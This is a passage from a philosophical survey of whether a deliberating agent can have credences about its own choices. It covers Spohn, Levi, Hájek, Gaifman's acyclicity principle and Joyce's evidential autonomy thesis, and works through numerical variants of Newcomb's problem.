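The argument stands for anyone who defines credences by bets. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that disputes over the thesis are often terminological, because it holds in a model that defines credence operationally but fails in a trivial extension of that model.

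### Whether an act-credence has any use

Spohn's other argument does not depend on bets. To choose, an agent needs to know what is likely to result from each act and how much it would like those results. It then does the act it likes most, which Spohn says it does "be its probability as it may". The evidential formulas for Newcomb's problem fit this description, since they contain r but not p. Spohn also thinks that a decision model should contain only what can be discovered from the agent's choices or preferences, and p cannot be. He therefore rejects Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns probabilities to acts as it does to any other event, and prefers Peter Fishburn's, which assigns probabilities to the consequences of each act but not to the acts themselves.

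Hájek answers that some decision theories do use act-credences, the agent's credences about its own acts. Jeffrey's theory, for example, relies on the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the act. This answer is not very strong, because Hájek himself would rather treat conditional probability as basic. Rabinowicz also explains how evidential decision theory could do without act-credences, by allowing gaps in the agent's probabilities as long as they could be filled in without contradiction.

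Causal decision theory is a better example. It requires credences about what depends on what, and Hájek points out that when these dependencies are correlated with the agent's acts, an agent without act-credences cannot have credences about them. This does not affect the choice in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing dominates and so is better for every q. Neither choice dominates in Slezak's variant, where the million is in whichever box the Predictor expects the agent not to take, so a causal decision theorist with no act-credence can't say which box is better. An evidential decision theorist doesn't need an act-credence, because at r = 0.99 each box is worth $10,000 on the supposition that she takes it.

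Levi accepts this consequence and counts it against causal decision theory. He thinks the thesis also refutes Jeffrey's theory, and that the surviving versions of expected utility theory use only the probabilities of consequences given each option. So the uselessness argument will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who can reply that act-credences are useful because her theory is correct and needs them.

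Even if act-credences had no use in choosing, people might still have them. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott, that in the standard theory someone's preferences among events she cannot influence make no difference to her choice, but she can still have them. Hájek thinks that credences mainly serve to represent uncertainty, and a person who is still deliberating is uncertain what she will do. He also cites Brian Skyrms's model, in which deliberating largely consists of revising act-credences.

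### Whether the other options stay open

Levi's central argument is that a rule telling an agent to choose its best option excludes nothing if the agent is already certain what it will choose. Suppose an agent knows that it is rational and that two-boxing is best. It is then certain that it will take both boxes. By the weak thesis, an act that the agent is certain it won't do is not one of its options, so two-boxing is the only option left.

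Levi uses bets to show that an agent with act-credences must be certain in this way. Suppose someone offers the causal decision theorist a bet that costs $100 and pays $100 if she takes both boxes. She now has four options, which the table values relative to one-boxing without the bet:

| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Takes one box | −$100 | $0 |

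She prefers to take both boxes anyway, and if she does, the bet costs her nothing. She should therefore be willing to pay as much as the bet could return, so her betting rate for two-boxing is 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will two-box. Levi accepts that an agent can believe without contradiction that she has only one option. But if this happened in every decision, principles of rational choice would never rule anything out, which he calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He gives up act-credences to avoid this result.

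Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do each on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, the causal decision theorist is willing to buy the bet and take both boxes, but the bet is a bad purchase if she has any doubt that she will take both, because it can at best return the $100 she paid.

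Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise. Buying the bet and taking both boxes is one of her four options, and regarding something as an option means believing that one will do it if one chooses it. She could consider the bet on its own only if she did not control how many boxes she took, and then she would not be deliberating about the boxes.

This answer supports the betting rate of 1 but weakens the inference from that rate to a credence. She would pay the full $100 because she can make the bet win and prefers to do so, so her willingness to pay is not a forecast based on the evidence. Levi himself says that a betting rate of this kind does not reveal how probable she thinks the act is, and that his argument was always conditional on equating the two. A critic who rejects the equation can therefore keep p without accepting that it must be 0 or 1.

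Hájek attacks the same argument without relying on bets:

- A rational agent need not be certain that it is rational, and its evidence will rarely justify such certainty.
- An agent certain that it will choose rationally may still need time to find out which option is rational. Until it does, options that it will later reject remain possible as far as it knows. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer at once would have no need to deliberate.
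- A diner who is certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white.
- When two options are equally good, nothing rules out either of them, but the agent still has a real choice. If she settles it by tossing a fair coin, her credence in each option should be one half.

The second point matters most for Newcomb's problem. Someone who has read the arguments for both answers can be confident that she will do whatever she finds most convincing and still not know what that will be. Only the weak thesis, or something close to it, seems right in Levi's argument. An agent that is already certain what it will do, and does not intend to reconsider, has little left to deliberate about, but this gives no reason to deny that it could have had a credence of 0.7 in that choice before it became certain.

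### Gaps that spread

Spohn noticed that his rule cannot apply to acts alone. If an event is more likely given an act than given its alternative, anyone who has those two conditional probabilities and a probability for the event can calculate a probability for the act. He therefore bans unconditional probabilities for all such events as well. In Newcomb's problem, the ban covers the agent's credence that the million is in the box. A bystander who trusts the Predictor may think it 60 percent likely that the million is there, but the agent is not allowed to assign this any probability, even though the Predictor decided yesterday whether to put the money in.

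Hájek presses this consequence with everyday examples. A man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The thesis implies that he can have no credence about whether she will worry. If he thinks his twin will choose as he does, he can have no credence about the twin's choice either. Someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, who expects to choose the same way next Tuesday, can have no credence about what she will eat then. The thesis also rules out beliefs that are less closely tied to the choice. The man cannot think it 90 percent likely that he will go on holiday somewhere, because that would limit his credence that he will go to Italy to at most 0.9.

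A defender can accept all these gaps and point out that they affect choices less than one might expect. Suppose someone offers the agent in Newcomb's problem either $1 or a ticket that pays $10 if the million is in the box. Without q, the ticket has no expected value. But the agent can decide about the ticket and the boxes together. At r = 0.99, the ticket is worth $9.90 supposing the agent one-boxes and 10 cents supposing the agent two-boxes. An evidential decision theorist can therefore compare all four combinations without a value for q.

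The view's consequences for belief are harder to limit. At noon a diner may think it 50 percent likely that she will order red wine that evening. On this view, she must lose that credence when she starts to deliberate at seven, and she may regain it once she has decided. Hájek objects that she has learned nothing in between that would justify losing it. People are supposed to revise credences when they get new evidence, and she still has the evidence for her noon estimate. Long deliberations make the problem worse. Someone may spend weeks choosing between jobs at two universities. If one raises its offer by $10,000, it is natural for her to think she is more likely to go there, although she hasn't decided.

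Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading, on which the diner keeps her credence as a believer but screens it off from the part of her mind that makes the choice. This explains how she can remember her estimate and the evidence for it. It also means replacing the claim that a deliberating agent has no act-credence with the claim that she can have one but is restricted in what she may use it for.

The gaps also affect game theory. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Each player then knows that he is rational, and if he can work out which acts are rational, he knows that he will not do the others, contrary to the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks that game theory could usually make do with a weaker assumption, that each player believes the others are rational, believes that they believe the same of the others, and so on, without having to believe it of himself.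 He is less sure how to repair Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, a solution in which players coordinate through signals. Aumann gives all players the same initial probabilities for every combination of acts, and adding these up gives each player a probability for each of his own acts.

### Two readings of a track record

Levi reads Newcomb's problem as specifying the probability of each choice given the forecast. The evidential calculation needs the reverse, the probability of each forecast given the choice, and the agent can't derive that without a value for q. Levi had drawn this distinction decades earlier in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975).

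Suppose that, of the people the Predictor expected to one-box, 90 percent did so, and that of those it expected to two-box, 90 percent did so. The agent adopts these figures as its own credences. Its act-credence is then p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), and the evidential payoffs depend on q:

| Box-credence q | Act-credence p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
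| 0.0001 | 0.10008 | $899 | $1,011 |

The second row is easier to follow with a million players. The Predictor's forecasts of each kind are still right 90 percent of the time. The Predictor expects only 100 players to one-box, and 90 of them do. It expects the other 999,900 to two-box, but 99,990 of them take one box and find it empty. Only 90 of the 100,080 one-boxers therefore get the million, and one-boxers average about $899 each. All 899,920 two-boxers get the $1,000, and 10 of them also get the million, so two-boxers average about $1,011.

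One-boxing has the higher evidential payoff for any q between about 0.00011 and 0.99989, so the agent needs only a rough idea of q. But on the strong thesis the agent may not have even a rough idea, because q and the track record together determine p. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems, and so cannot be cases where causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals.

This conclusion depends on whether the track record gives the probability of a prediction given the choice, or of a choice given the prediction. Under Neal's conditions it gives the agent r, here 0.9, and then neither the evidential calculation nor the dominance argument needs q or p. The two theories therefore still disagree when the agent has no credence about its own choice. A theory of the kind Levi still allows, which uses only the probabilities of consequences given each option, recommends taking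 one box here.

Levi's reading also fits badly with the strong thesis, even before the agent has a value for q. If the probability of one-boxing is 0.9 given one forecast and 0.1 given the other, then p must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that adopts the track record in this form therefore already accepts limits on p, whereas an agent that adopts r accepts limits only on q.

Someone who hears only that the Predictor is "right 90 percent of the time" may take this to mean both that each choice has a 90 percent chance of having been forecast and that each forecast has a 90 percent chance of being right. Rabinowicz observes that conditional probabilities running in both directions are enough to determine the unconditional ones. If p is the agent's probability of one-boxing and q is its probability that one-boxing was forecast, the two readings give q = 0.1 + 0.8p and p = 0.1 + 0.8q, and the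 only solution is p = q = 0.5. An agent that leans towards one-boxing, with p = 0.7, must therefore give up one of the readings. If it keeps the first, with the chance r that its choice was correctly forecast set at 0.9, it should give a forecast of one-boxing about a 95 percent chance of being right and a forecast of two-boxing about a 79 percent chance. These two figures change with p, but the expected payoffs it calculates from r do not.

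## The view that reasons for a choice may not refer to the choosing

An agent could have an act-credence and still be wrong to reason from it. Gaifman thinks that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act but not to the agent's choosing it. Spohn's and Levi's bans on self-prediction follow from this rule, yet Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He introduces the rule with two stories in which an agent breaks it and cannot reach a stable decision.

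### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Adam can take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20. Mr. Z, whom Adam knows to be a perfect reasoner and completely trustworthy, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, because $20 is better than $10. But if Adam takes one box expecting $110, he is acting rationally and Z owes him nothing. The same is true if he takes both boxes expecting $120. He will immediately regret whatever he does to get the bonus, because the other choice now looks better.

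Gaifman calls this puzzle the Irrational Man and compares it to the Liar sentence, with "irrational" in place of "false". On his definitions, a choice is irrational if the agent believes some other option is better, and rational in the strong sense if the agent believes no other option is better. If the agent has neither belief, the choice is neither irrational nor strongly rational, much as the Liar sentence may be neither true nor false. Adam might therefore conclude that he cannot earn the bonus, and take the $20. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, then taking one is irrational after all and should earn the bonus. The sentence "This sentence is not true" raises a similar problem, because if it has no truth value, then it is not true, and so it seems to be right.

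Gaifman's solution is that Adam should leave Z's promise out of his reasoning and take both boxes, because the promise gives him no goal to pursue while he deliberates. The promise still has an ordinary meaning for everyone else. If Adam takes one box on a whim, believing it is the worse choice, Z owes him $100, and Adam will probably be surprised to get it. Gaifman compares this to the remark "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone except Moore can coherently make.

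Koons (1992) adapts the example in the *Introduction* to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*. Columna may take an empty box or a box with $100, and she gets an extra $1,000 if her choice is irrational. Koons argues that taking the empty box is irrational if and only if it is not irrational. Gaifman would reject the first half of this argument, in which the prospect of the bonus makes the empty box the rational choice.

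Newcomb's problem is closer to "This sentence is true" than to the Liar. Gaifman thinks that sentence is as faulty as the Liar, since anyone who tries to find out whether it is true ends up in an endless loop. In his parallel story for it, Z offers the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. But the bonus can't give him an extra motive. If he paid someone $11 to open the second box, he would gain only $10 from it, so he would be acting irrationally and would lose the bonus.

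### Cassandra and the loan

In the second story, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behavior, warns Eve that he will probably not keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears about this. Eve averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra a weight that depends on her record. Not lending is worth 0 to Eve, and lending works out as follows:

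| Result of lending | Value to Eve | Eve's own probability | Cassandra's probability | Average, weight 0.8 on Cassandra | Average, weight 0.7 on Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| **Expected value of lending** | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | +0.36 |

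Whichever decision Eve makes removes her reason for making it. Cassandra's weight starts at 0.8, so Eve should refuse. But refusing makes Cassandra's prediction about Eve false. If this lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36 and Eve should lend. Lending makes the prediction true and raises Cassandra's weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse again.

The same thing can happen with a simple rule of thumb. Suppose Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80 percent of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart, which favors lending. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record becomes eight out of nine, or 89 percent, and Eve should have listened to her. If Eve refuses, it becomes seven out of nine, or 78 percent, and Eve should have followed her heart.

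The loop occurs only if one mistake would lower Cassandra's weight below about 0.73, the point at which lending breaks even in the table. If the mistake lowered it only to 0.75, Eve would refuse and have no reason to reconsider. The loop also depends on how Eve evaluates her options. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she values lending on the supposition that she lends, which puts Cassandra's weight above 0.8. Lending is then worth less than −0.86 and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses and the calculation ends. She may still regret it, because once she has refused, lending looks as if it would have been worth 0.36.

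Gaifman holds that Eve can't use Cassandra's expertise to guide a choice and also use that choice as evidence of the expertise. He would have her ignore the prediction about herself, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse. Cassandra's mistake then counts against her the next time someone consults her. He treats the opposite case the same way. Jonah gives Eve advice and adds that he knows she will take it. Taking it would confirm his skill, which seems to give her a further reason to take it, but Gaifman does not allow this reason either.

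### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman writes a choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A describes something the agent can bring about. His acyclicity principle lets R refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. If there are several options, the reasons may refer to each of them but not to the agent's choosing among them.

Gaifman argues for the principle directly as well as from the paradoxes. If Z offers you $100 to make A true, you have a reason to make A true. Suppose Z instead offers you $100 for choosing to make A true, and attaches a device to your head to check that you really intend it. You can make A true and act determined, but Gaifman thinks it makes no sense to try to have an intention in order to have that intention.

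The view has an exemption for signalling to other people. Someone may go to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, so that the friend will know she chose to come. Her reason refers to her own choosing, but only as something the friend will believe. A choice counts as a signal only if it affects the other person's beliefs about that choice. The Predictor formed its belief about the agent's choice before the agent chose, so a two-boxer would say the exemption does not apply in Newcomb's problem.

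Gaifman takes a narrow view of what counts as choosing. Suppose someone decides to take whichever option a slow calculation favors, and a friend who calculates faster tells her the answer. She can act on it because she has already made her choice and only has to carry it out. He says the same of people who toss a coin or go by their feelings. In his view, someone who estimates how likely she is to accept a job offer has handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits she knows. This gives him an answer to Hájek's example of a person who spends weeks choosing between two universities. It also makes the principle hard to test, since he can redescribe any act-credence as a credence about such a partner.

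Stamatios Gerogiorgakis argued in 2016 that an agent can respect the principle and still end up in a loop. *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox* (Spalding 2025) retells his example, an ancient puzzle in which a crocodile promises to return a stolen child if and only if the parents correctly guess what it will do. Suppose they guess that it will eat the child. Eating the child makes them right, so it should have returned the child, but returning the child makes them wrong, so it should have kept the child. Gerogiorgakis treats the puzzle as a game and finds that this guess is part of its equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The parents therefore enter the loop by ordinary strategic reasoning. Gaifman could answer that the fault is in the promise, which the crocodile cannot keep once the parents have guessed this way. The Predictor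 in Newcomb's problem can always make the contents of the box match its forecast, so it does not face this difficulty.

### Independence and the inequality

Any estimate of how likely one is to choose A refers implicitly to the choosing, so the principle does not allow it as a reason. Gaifman thus reaches the same conclusions as Spohn and Levi, who argue from betting. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* mentions their arguments alongside his. He doesn't object to act-credences in a model as long as they make no difference to the deliberation. He is more concerned about credences that bring in an opinion about the choice indirectly.

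He therefore considers the events on which, in the agent's own judgment, its choice has no bearing. He calls them given-world events, and they usually include everything in the past. In its probabilistic form, the principle requires the agent's choices to be independent of all such events. Otherwise the agent could work out something about its own choice from its credences about the world. Gaifman shows this with an inequality, in which X is a choice and Y is a given-world event:

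P(Y) − P(Y given not-X) ≤ P(X)

This holds because Y happens either with X or without it. The probability of Y together with X is at most P(X), and the probability of Y without X is at most P(Y given not-X), so P(Y) is at most P(X) + P(Y given not-X).

In Newcomb's problem, let X be one-boxing and Y be the million being in the box. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.99, the probability of the million given two-boxing is 0.01, so the agent's act-credence p must be at least 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79. Applying the inequality to two-boxing and an empty box shows that the credence in two-boxing is at least 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, so p is at most 0.81. The exact value is about 0.806. The inequality is less precise than the exact formula but requires less information. An agent with these credences about the million and about two-boxers is committed to a p of at least 0.79, even if it has no idea how well the Predictor forecasts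 one-boxers.

An agent that takes the box's contents as given must avoid this by treating them as independent of its choice. The million then has a probability of 0.8 whether the agent takes one box or two. This is the game Wolpert and Benford attribute to two-boxers, in which the Predictor has no skill.

### Similar players and similar coins

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it matters whether a reason refers to an act or to choosing it. Douglas Hofstadter appealed to symmetry to defend cooperation between rational players. Gaifman objects that each player's reason refers to her own choosing, because she infers what the other will do from the fact that rational players choose alike. She could also take this circular reasoning a step further and conclude that, if the other player will cooperate for this reason, she does better by defecting. Gaifman makes the same objection to identical twins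 who argue that they will choose alike because they reason alike.

Gaifman does accept a version that refers only to acts: there might be evidence, independent of anyone's reasoning, that whatever one player does, the other does too. But he denies that similarity alone is such evidence. David Lewis had argued that fairly similar players would match often enough for the evidential calculation to favor cooperation. With payoffs like those in Newcomb's problem, the average probability of matching need only exceed 0.5005. Gaifman points out that two identical coins, tossed in separate rooms, match only half the time. Even a matching probability of 0.5005 would mean a correlation of 0.001 between the coins, and distinguishing that from chance would take about four million pairs of tosses.

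The coins are independent, however, only because we already know that they are fair. Suppose instead that both come from the same batch, whose coins are equally likely to all land heads 90 percent of the time or all land heads 10 percent of the time. Each coin then has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but if the first does, the chance that the second does too rises to 82 percent. A player is in a similar position if she does not know what kind of reasoner she and her twin are. Gaifman could still reply that this evidence is about how she chooses, so she may not use it as a reason.

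### Why Gaifman takes one box

The principle seems to favor two-boxing. The dominance argument refers only to the boxes and their contents, while the evidential argument uses the agent's choice as evidence about a forecast of that choice. Gaifman avoids this problem by removing the Predictor, which he thinks adds an obvious but unnecessary cycle. In his version, a past event determines whether the opaque box contains the money. Eve has played many times and watched others play. The event had nearly always happened when the player took one box and almost never when the player took both. Her reason for one-boxing is that if she takes one box, she will probably find a large sum in it, which refers to taking the box but not to choosing to take it.

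Gaifman admits the dominance argument is strong. He imagines Eve's family and friends among the spectators. They can see into the box, and Eve knows they all want her to take both. But if she does, she finds the box empty. He thinks her ignorance is like a physical barrier, and that her friends might as well be on another planet.

Gaifman's answer depends on whether the contents are a given-world event. If they are, Eve's choice must be independent of them and the evidential argument is cyclic. He denies that they are, even though they were settled in the past. He thinks Eve, after all she has seen, cannot claim that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. The ordinary idea of causation conflicts here with the idea of an agent as someone who can affect the outcome, and he sides with agency.

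Gaifman also rejects Lewis's reply to the question of why two-boxers aren't rich, which was that this was not his fault. Gaifman grants that people may suffer for traits they cannot change, such as high intelligence, but argues that a two-boxer can take one box next time. He compares Lewis to someone who sees a coin land tails 90 times in 100 and still bets on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical. He also imagines a country where people play the game tens of thousands of times, with prizes of $10,000 in the opaque box and $10 in the other. He predicts that he would soon switch to one-boxing and suspects that Lewis would too.

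### What the principle leaves undecided

The agent must decide what its choice has a bearing on before it can apply the principle. With q = 0.8 for an agent that counts the contents as given, and r = 0.99 for one that does not, the evidential payoffs are:

| How the agent regards the contents | Probability of the million given one-boxing | Probability of the million given two-boxing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
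|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | 0.8 | 0.8 | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Not given | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Both rows satisfy the principle. It excludes only an agent that takes the boxes' contents as given and also uses 0.99 and 0.01 as its conditional probabilities. The principle therefore does not determine which choice is right. Wolpert and Benford think whoever poses the problem must say how the choice and the prediction are related, whereas Gaifman leaves this to the agent.

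Gaifman offers no general test for whether a choice has a bearing on something. He says that causation usually settles the question but may not in extreme cases. In the Cassandra story, Eve's choice is evidence about Cassandra's skill but doesn't change it, so he treats the skill as given. The same reasoning would make the contents of the box given. The main difference between the cases is that Eve has seen many rounds of the Newcomb game. But if a strong enough record always shows that a choice has a bearing on something, the principle can exclude only correlations for which the agent has little evidence.

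It also matters that Gaifman removed the Predictor. Suppose Eve decides to take both boxes, but her hand slips and she leaves with only the opaque one. She should expect to find the money in it if the money is correlated with what players do, but she should expect it to be empty if a Predictor foresaw her decision. In the standard problem, then, the money is correlated with the agent's decision, and it is hard to see how a reason for one-boxing could avoid referring to that decision. Gaifman's argument works better when the correlation is unexplained than when the agent believes someone has predicted its decision.

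A causal decision theorist would say that an event can be correlated with her choice even if her choice has no effect on it. Neal quotes Lewis as saying it is "essential" to calculate utility with unconditional credences about how things depend on one's acts. The theorist can therefore believe that the million is 99 percent likely given one-boxing and 1 percent likely given two-boxing, and still leave these figures out of her calculation. Her reason for two-boxing is dominance, which refers to neither her choosing nor her act-credence, so she can satisfy the acyclicity principle without giving up her belief in the Predictor's skill.

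The chooser will probably explain the predictor's skill by an earlier state of her mind that caused both the forecast and her choice. Gaifman might object, because he thinks that a deliberating agent cannot coherently regard its own choosing as caused by events beyond its control. But she can believe the explanation without using it as a reason for taking both boxes, just as she believes other facts about herself that have no role in her decision.

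The comparison with the coin also seems unfair to the two-boxer. The person who keeps betting on heads has a false belief about the coin, whereas the two-boxer can accept all the evidence. If r = 0.99 and she is certain that she will take both boxes, she thinks the opaque box is 99 percent likely to be empty and will bet accordingly. She and Gaifman can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

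Gaifman's prediction about Lewis concerns a repeated game, while Neal's conditions probably allow each person to play only once. If taking one box today makes it more likely that the box will be full tomorrow, causal decision theory can also recommend one-boxing. Giving up $10 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of $10,000 in a later round by more than a tenth of a percentage point. So Lewis could switch to one box without changing his theory. If earlier choices had no effect on later rounds, then under his theory he should keep taking both boxes and expect little more than $10 each time. Gaifman says that Lewis would then be a martyr to "a metaphysical theory of counterfactuals" rather than to rationality.

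## The view that deciding is itself a way of knowing what one will do

Gaifman thinks an agent should leave forecasts of its own choice out of its reasons. Yet people usually know what they are about to do, and seldom by studying themselves. Someone who decides to have tea can say at once that she will, without counting how often she has had it before. Some philosophers think this explains how an agent can accept that a Predictor has forecast its choice and still choose freely. On their view, the agent's belief about what it will do comes from its decision, so that belief need not follow earlier evidence.

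### Beliefs that make themselves true

*Epistemic freedom* (Velleman 1989) describes a freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible statements and be right. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) illustrates it with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some desire to do each. Velleman thinks that people also want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. Added to Tamsin's other desires, this motive may be enough to make her do whichever she believes she will do. Velleman identifies a decision with such a belief, provided the agent knows that the belief makes itself true.

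Evidence that Tamsin will do one of the two things does not take this freedom away. Velleman adapts an example in which a doctor tells a patient where the nurse will take him, and the nurse follows the doctor's word. Even if the doctor has conclusive evidence about where the patient will end up, he would still be right if he named a different room, because the nurse would then take the patient there. In the same way, Velleman holds, even complete evidence about an agent's motives cannot compel the agent herself to expect one act rather than another. The freedom does have limits, since Tamsin will not get to bed by believing that she will if somebody has glued her to her armchair.

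All of this is compatible with determinism. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman distinguishing two senses in which the future may be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not settle what will happen, and epistemically open if they do not settle how we must describe it to be correct. Velleman thinks that people who feel causally free are mistaking epistemic freedom for causal freedom, which they may lack. So even if the Predictor worked out the agent's choice from its brain, the agent could correctly say either "I will take one box" or "I will take both", whichever it decided on. The agent has no such freedom about the million, because believing that the money is in the box does not put it there.

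### Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis

Joyce built on Velleman's idea in a 2002 reply to Levi, which *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* quotes at length. He distinguishes the decision to act from the act itself. An agent that regards an act as under its control believes that the decision will cause the act, so it gives the act a probability of 1 given the decision. Joyce holds that the belief about the decision is the one that makes itself true. Fernandes explains that this belief is the decision rather than its cause, much as saying "I promise" is making a promise.

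Joyce therefore keeps the act-credence p that Levi wants to remove. He concedes to Spohn that p does not help justify a choice, but he thinks it is needed to explain how deliberation produces one. An agent's credence that it will decide on an act rises as the act looks better to it, and deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain that it will decide on that act. Joyce insists that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a fallacy, but an agent can avoid it while keeping p, as long as it leaves p out of its calculation of what any act is worth.

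White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* illustrates what is wrong with such reasoning. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, think you will probably stay in bed, and take this as a reason to get up. If the reason convinces you, it is no longer true that you will probably stay in bed, so the reason disappears. Taking the prediction as a reason to stay in bed is no better, since you can make it false by getting up.

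Joyce's rule is harder to apply when someone else has acted on a prediction. In Slezak's variant, the million is in whichever box the Predictor expects the agent not to take, so an agent likely to take X has evidence that the money is in Y. This gives the agent a reason to take Y that depends on p. Here p affects what each act is worth to the agent by changing its credence about where the money is, although the agent is not treating its own likely behavior as a recommendation. In Newcomb's problem, this effect never changes a causal decision theorist's choice, because two-boxing dominates.

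In his 2007 paper, Joyce states what he calls the evidential autonomy thesis: while an agent that considers itself free is deliberating, it "need not" fit its beliefs about what it will do to the evidence it already had. The thesis covers only acts that the agent is deliberating about now and thinks depend entirely on its decision, not acts that will result from later deliberations.

Suppose, then, that an agent learns that 99 percent of people like it take both boxes. An observer with no other information would put p at 0.01. If the Predictor is 99 percent reliable for either choice, the agent's credences and the causal payoffs are:

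| State of the agent | Act-credence p | Box-credence q | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the statistic | 0.01 | 0.0198 | $19,800 | $20,800 |
| Has decided to take both boxes | 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Has decided to take one box | 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

On Joyce's view, the first row does not bind the agent. If the agent decides to take one box, it has better evidence about its act than the statistic gave it. It also has evidence that the million is there, but it cannot keep that evidence and take both boxes. If it notices that two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more and decides to take both, it has changed its decision and moved to the second row.

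The agent may set the statistic aside as evidence about its own choice, but it still has to consider how the Predictor used it. If the Predictor knew only the statistic and so predicted two-boxing for everyone like this agent, an agent that decided to take one box should be certain that the box is empty.

Joyce also uses autonomy to answer Jeffrey, who came to think that Newcomb problems are not genuine decisions. According to Joyce, Jeffrey thought that agents in these problems have too much evidence about how their acts correlate with states of the world to see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replies that an agent's beliefs about the acts now open to it are so close to the causes of those acts that the agent can create evidence that outweighs the earlier correlations. For example, an onlooker who learns that the Predictor forecast two-boxing will expect the agent to take both boxes.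 If the agent learns of the same forecast and decides to take one box, it knows something that the onlooker does not. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and that they do count against evidential decision theory.

### Whether Joyce and Levi disagree

In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price argue that Joyce agrees in substance with Levi, though he presents himself as Levi's opponent. They start from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that an agent's present act is "something it is within our power to make true or false", not something whose truth the agent is trying to discover. For Ramsey, the agent first forms an intention, which then gives it evidence for a belief about what it will do. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief, but one that, unlike other beliefs, need not be supported by earlier evidence. Liu and Price therefore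 see little more than a difference in terminology.

They treat Levi in the same way. They take him to mean that a deliberating agent cannot predict its choice from evidence. Joyce says that deliberation requires prediction, but he means that the agent comes to believe something about its act by deciding on it. Levi can accept that deciding produces such a belief, and Joyce agrees that earlier evidence does not govern it.

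Fernandes thinks that Price's attempts to merge these views hide a real difference. Suppose Tamsin's partner, who is reliable about such things, tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes him. On Velleman's and Joyce's accounts, she can still sensibly deliberate about whether to go. On Levi's account she cannot, because she no longer regards staying up as a serious possibility. Joyce's account therefore implies that an agent in Newcomb's problem that is convinced it will take both boxes still has a decision to make, while Levi's implies that it does not. This disagreement is not just verbal, but it matters only when the agent is certain. For an agent whose p is 0.7, Liu and Price's diagnosis seems right.

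Fernandes argues mainly against the claim that agents may form beliefs about their acts without evidence. She says that a belief can be well supported once someone holds it, even if that person was not justified in forming it. She adapts a case from Rae Langton about a boy, here called Carlo, who gets whatever he believes Santa will bring, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Even if Carlo knows this, before he forms a belief he has no grounds for expecting a toy bear rather than a train. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber describes a simpler case, in which a mind-reader will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. Theoretical rationality seems to leave open whether you should believe it.

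Fernandes also doubts that knowing a belief would come true if one held it is enough to make anyone feel free. In one example, Raamy knows that if he believed he would swim in a certain river, he would do it. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is too frightened to form the belief, so he does not feel free to swim there. She suspects that Velleman and Joyce tacitly assume that people can believe things at will, an ability no easier to explain than the freedom they set out to explain.

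These objections count much more against the idea that a decision is a belief than against Ramsey's view that an agent first decides for practical reasons and then has evidence of what it will do. That sequence is enough for an agent in Newcomb's problem to form a belief about its choice without relying on statistics about similar agents.

### Why the question about one's act becomes a question about reasons

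Earlier evidence can remain relevant even when a belief makes itself true. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence printed on each side, one reporting heads and the other tails. Whichever sentence lands face up will be correct, but someone who knows that the coin is biased still has evidence about the result before the toss. Liu and Price ask why a choice should be different, and find the answer in what Richard Moran, following Roy Edgley, calls transparency.

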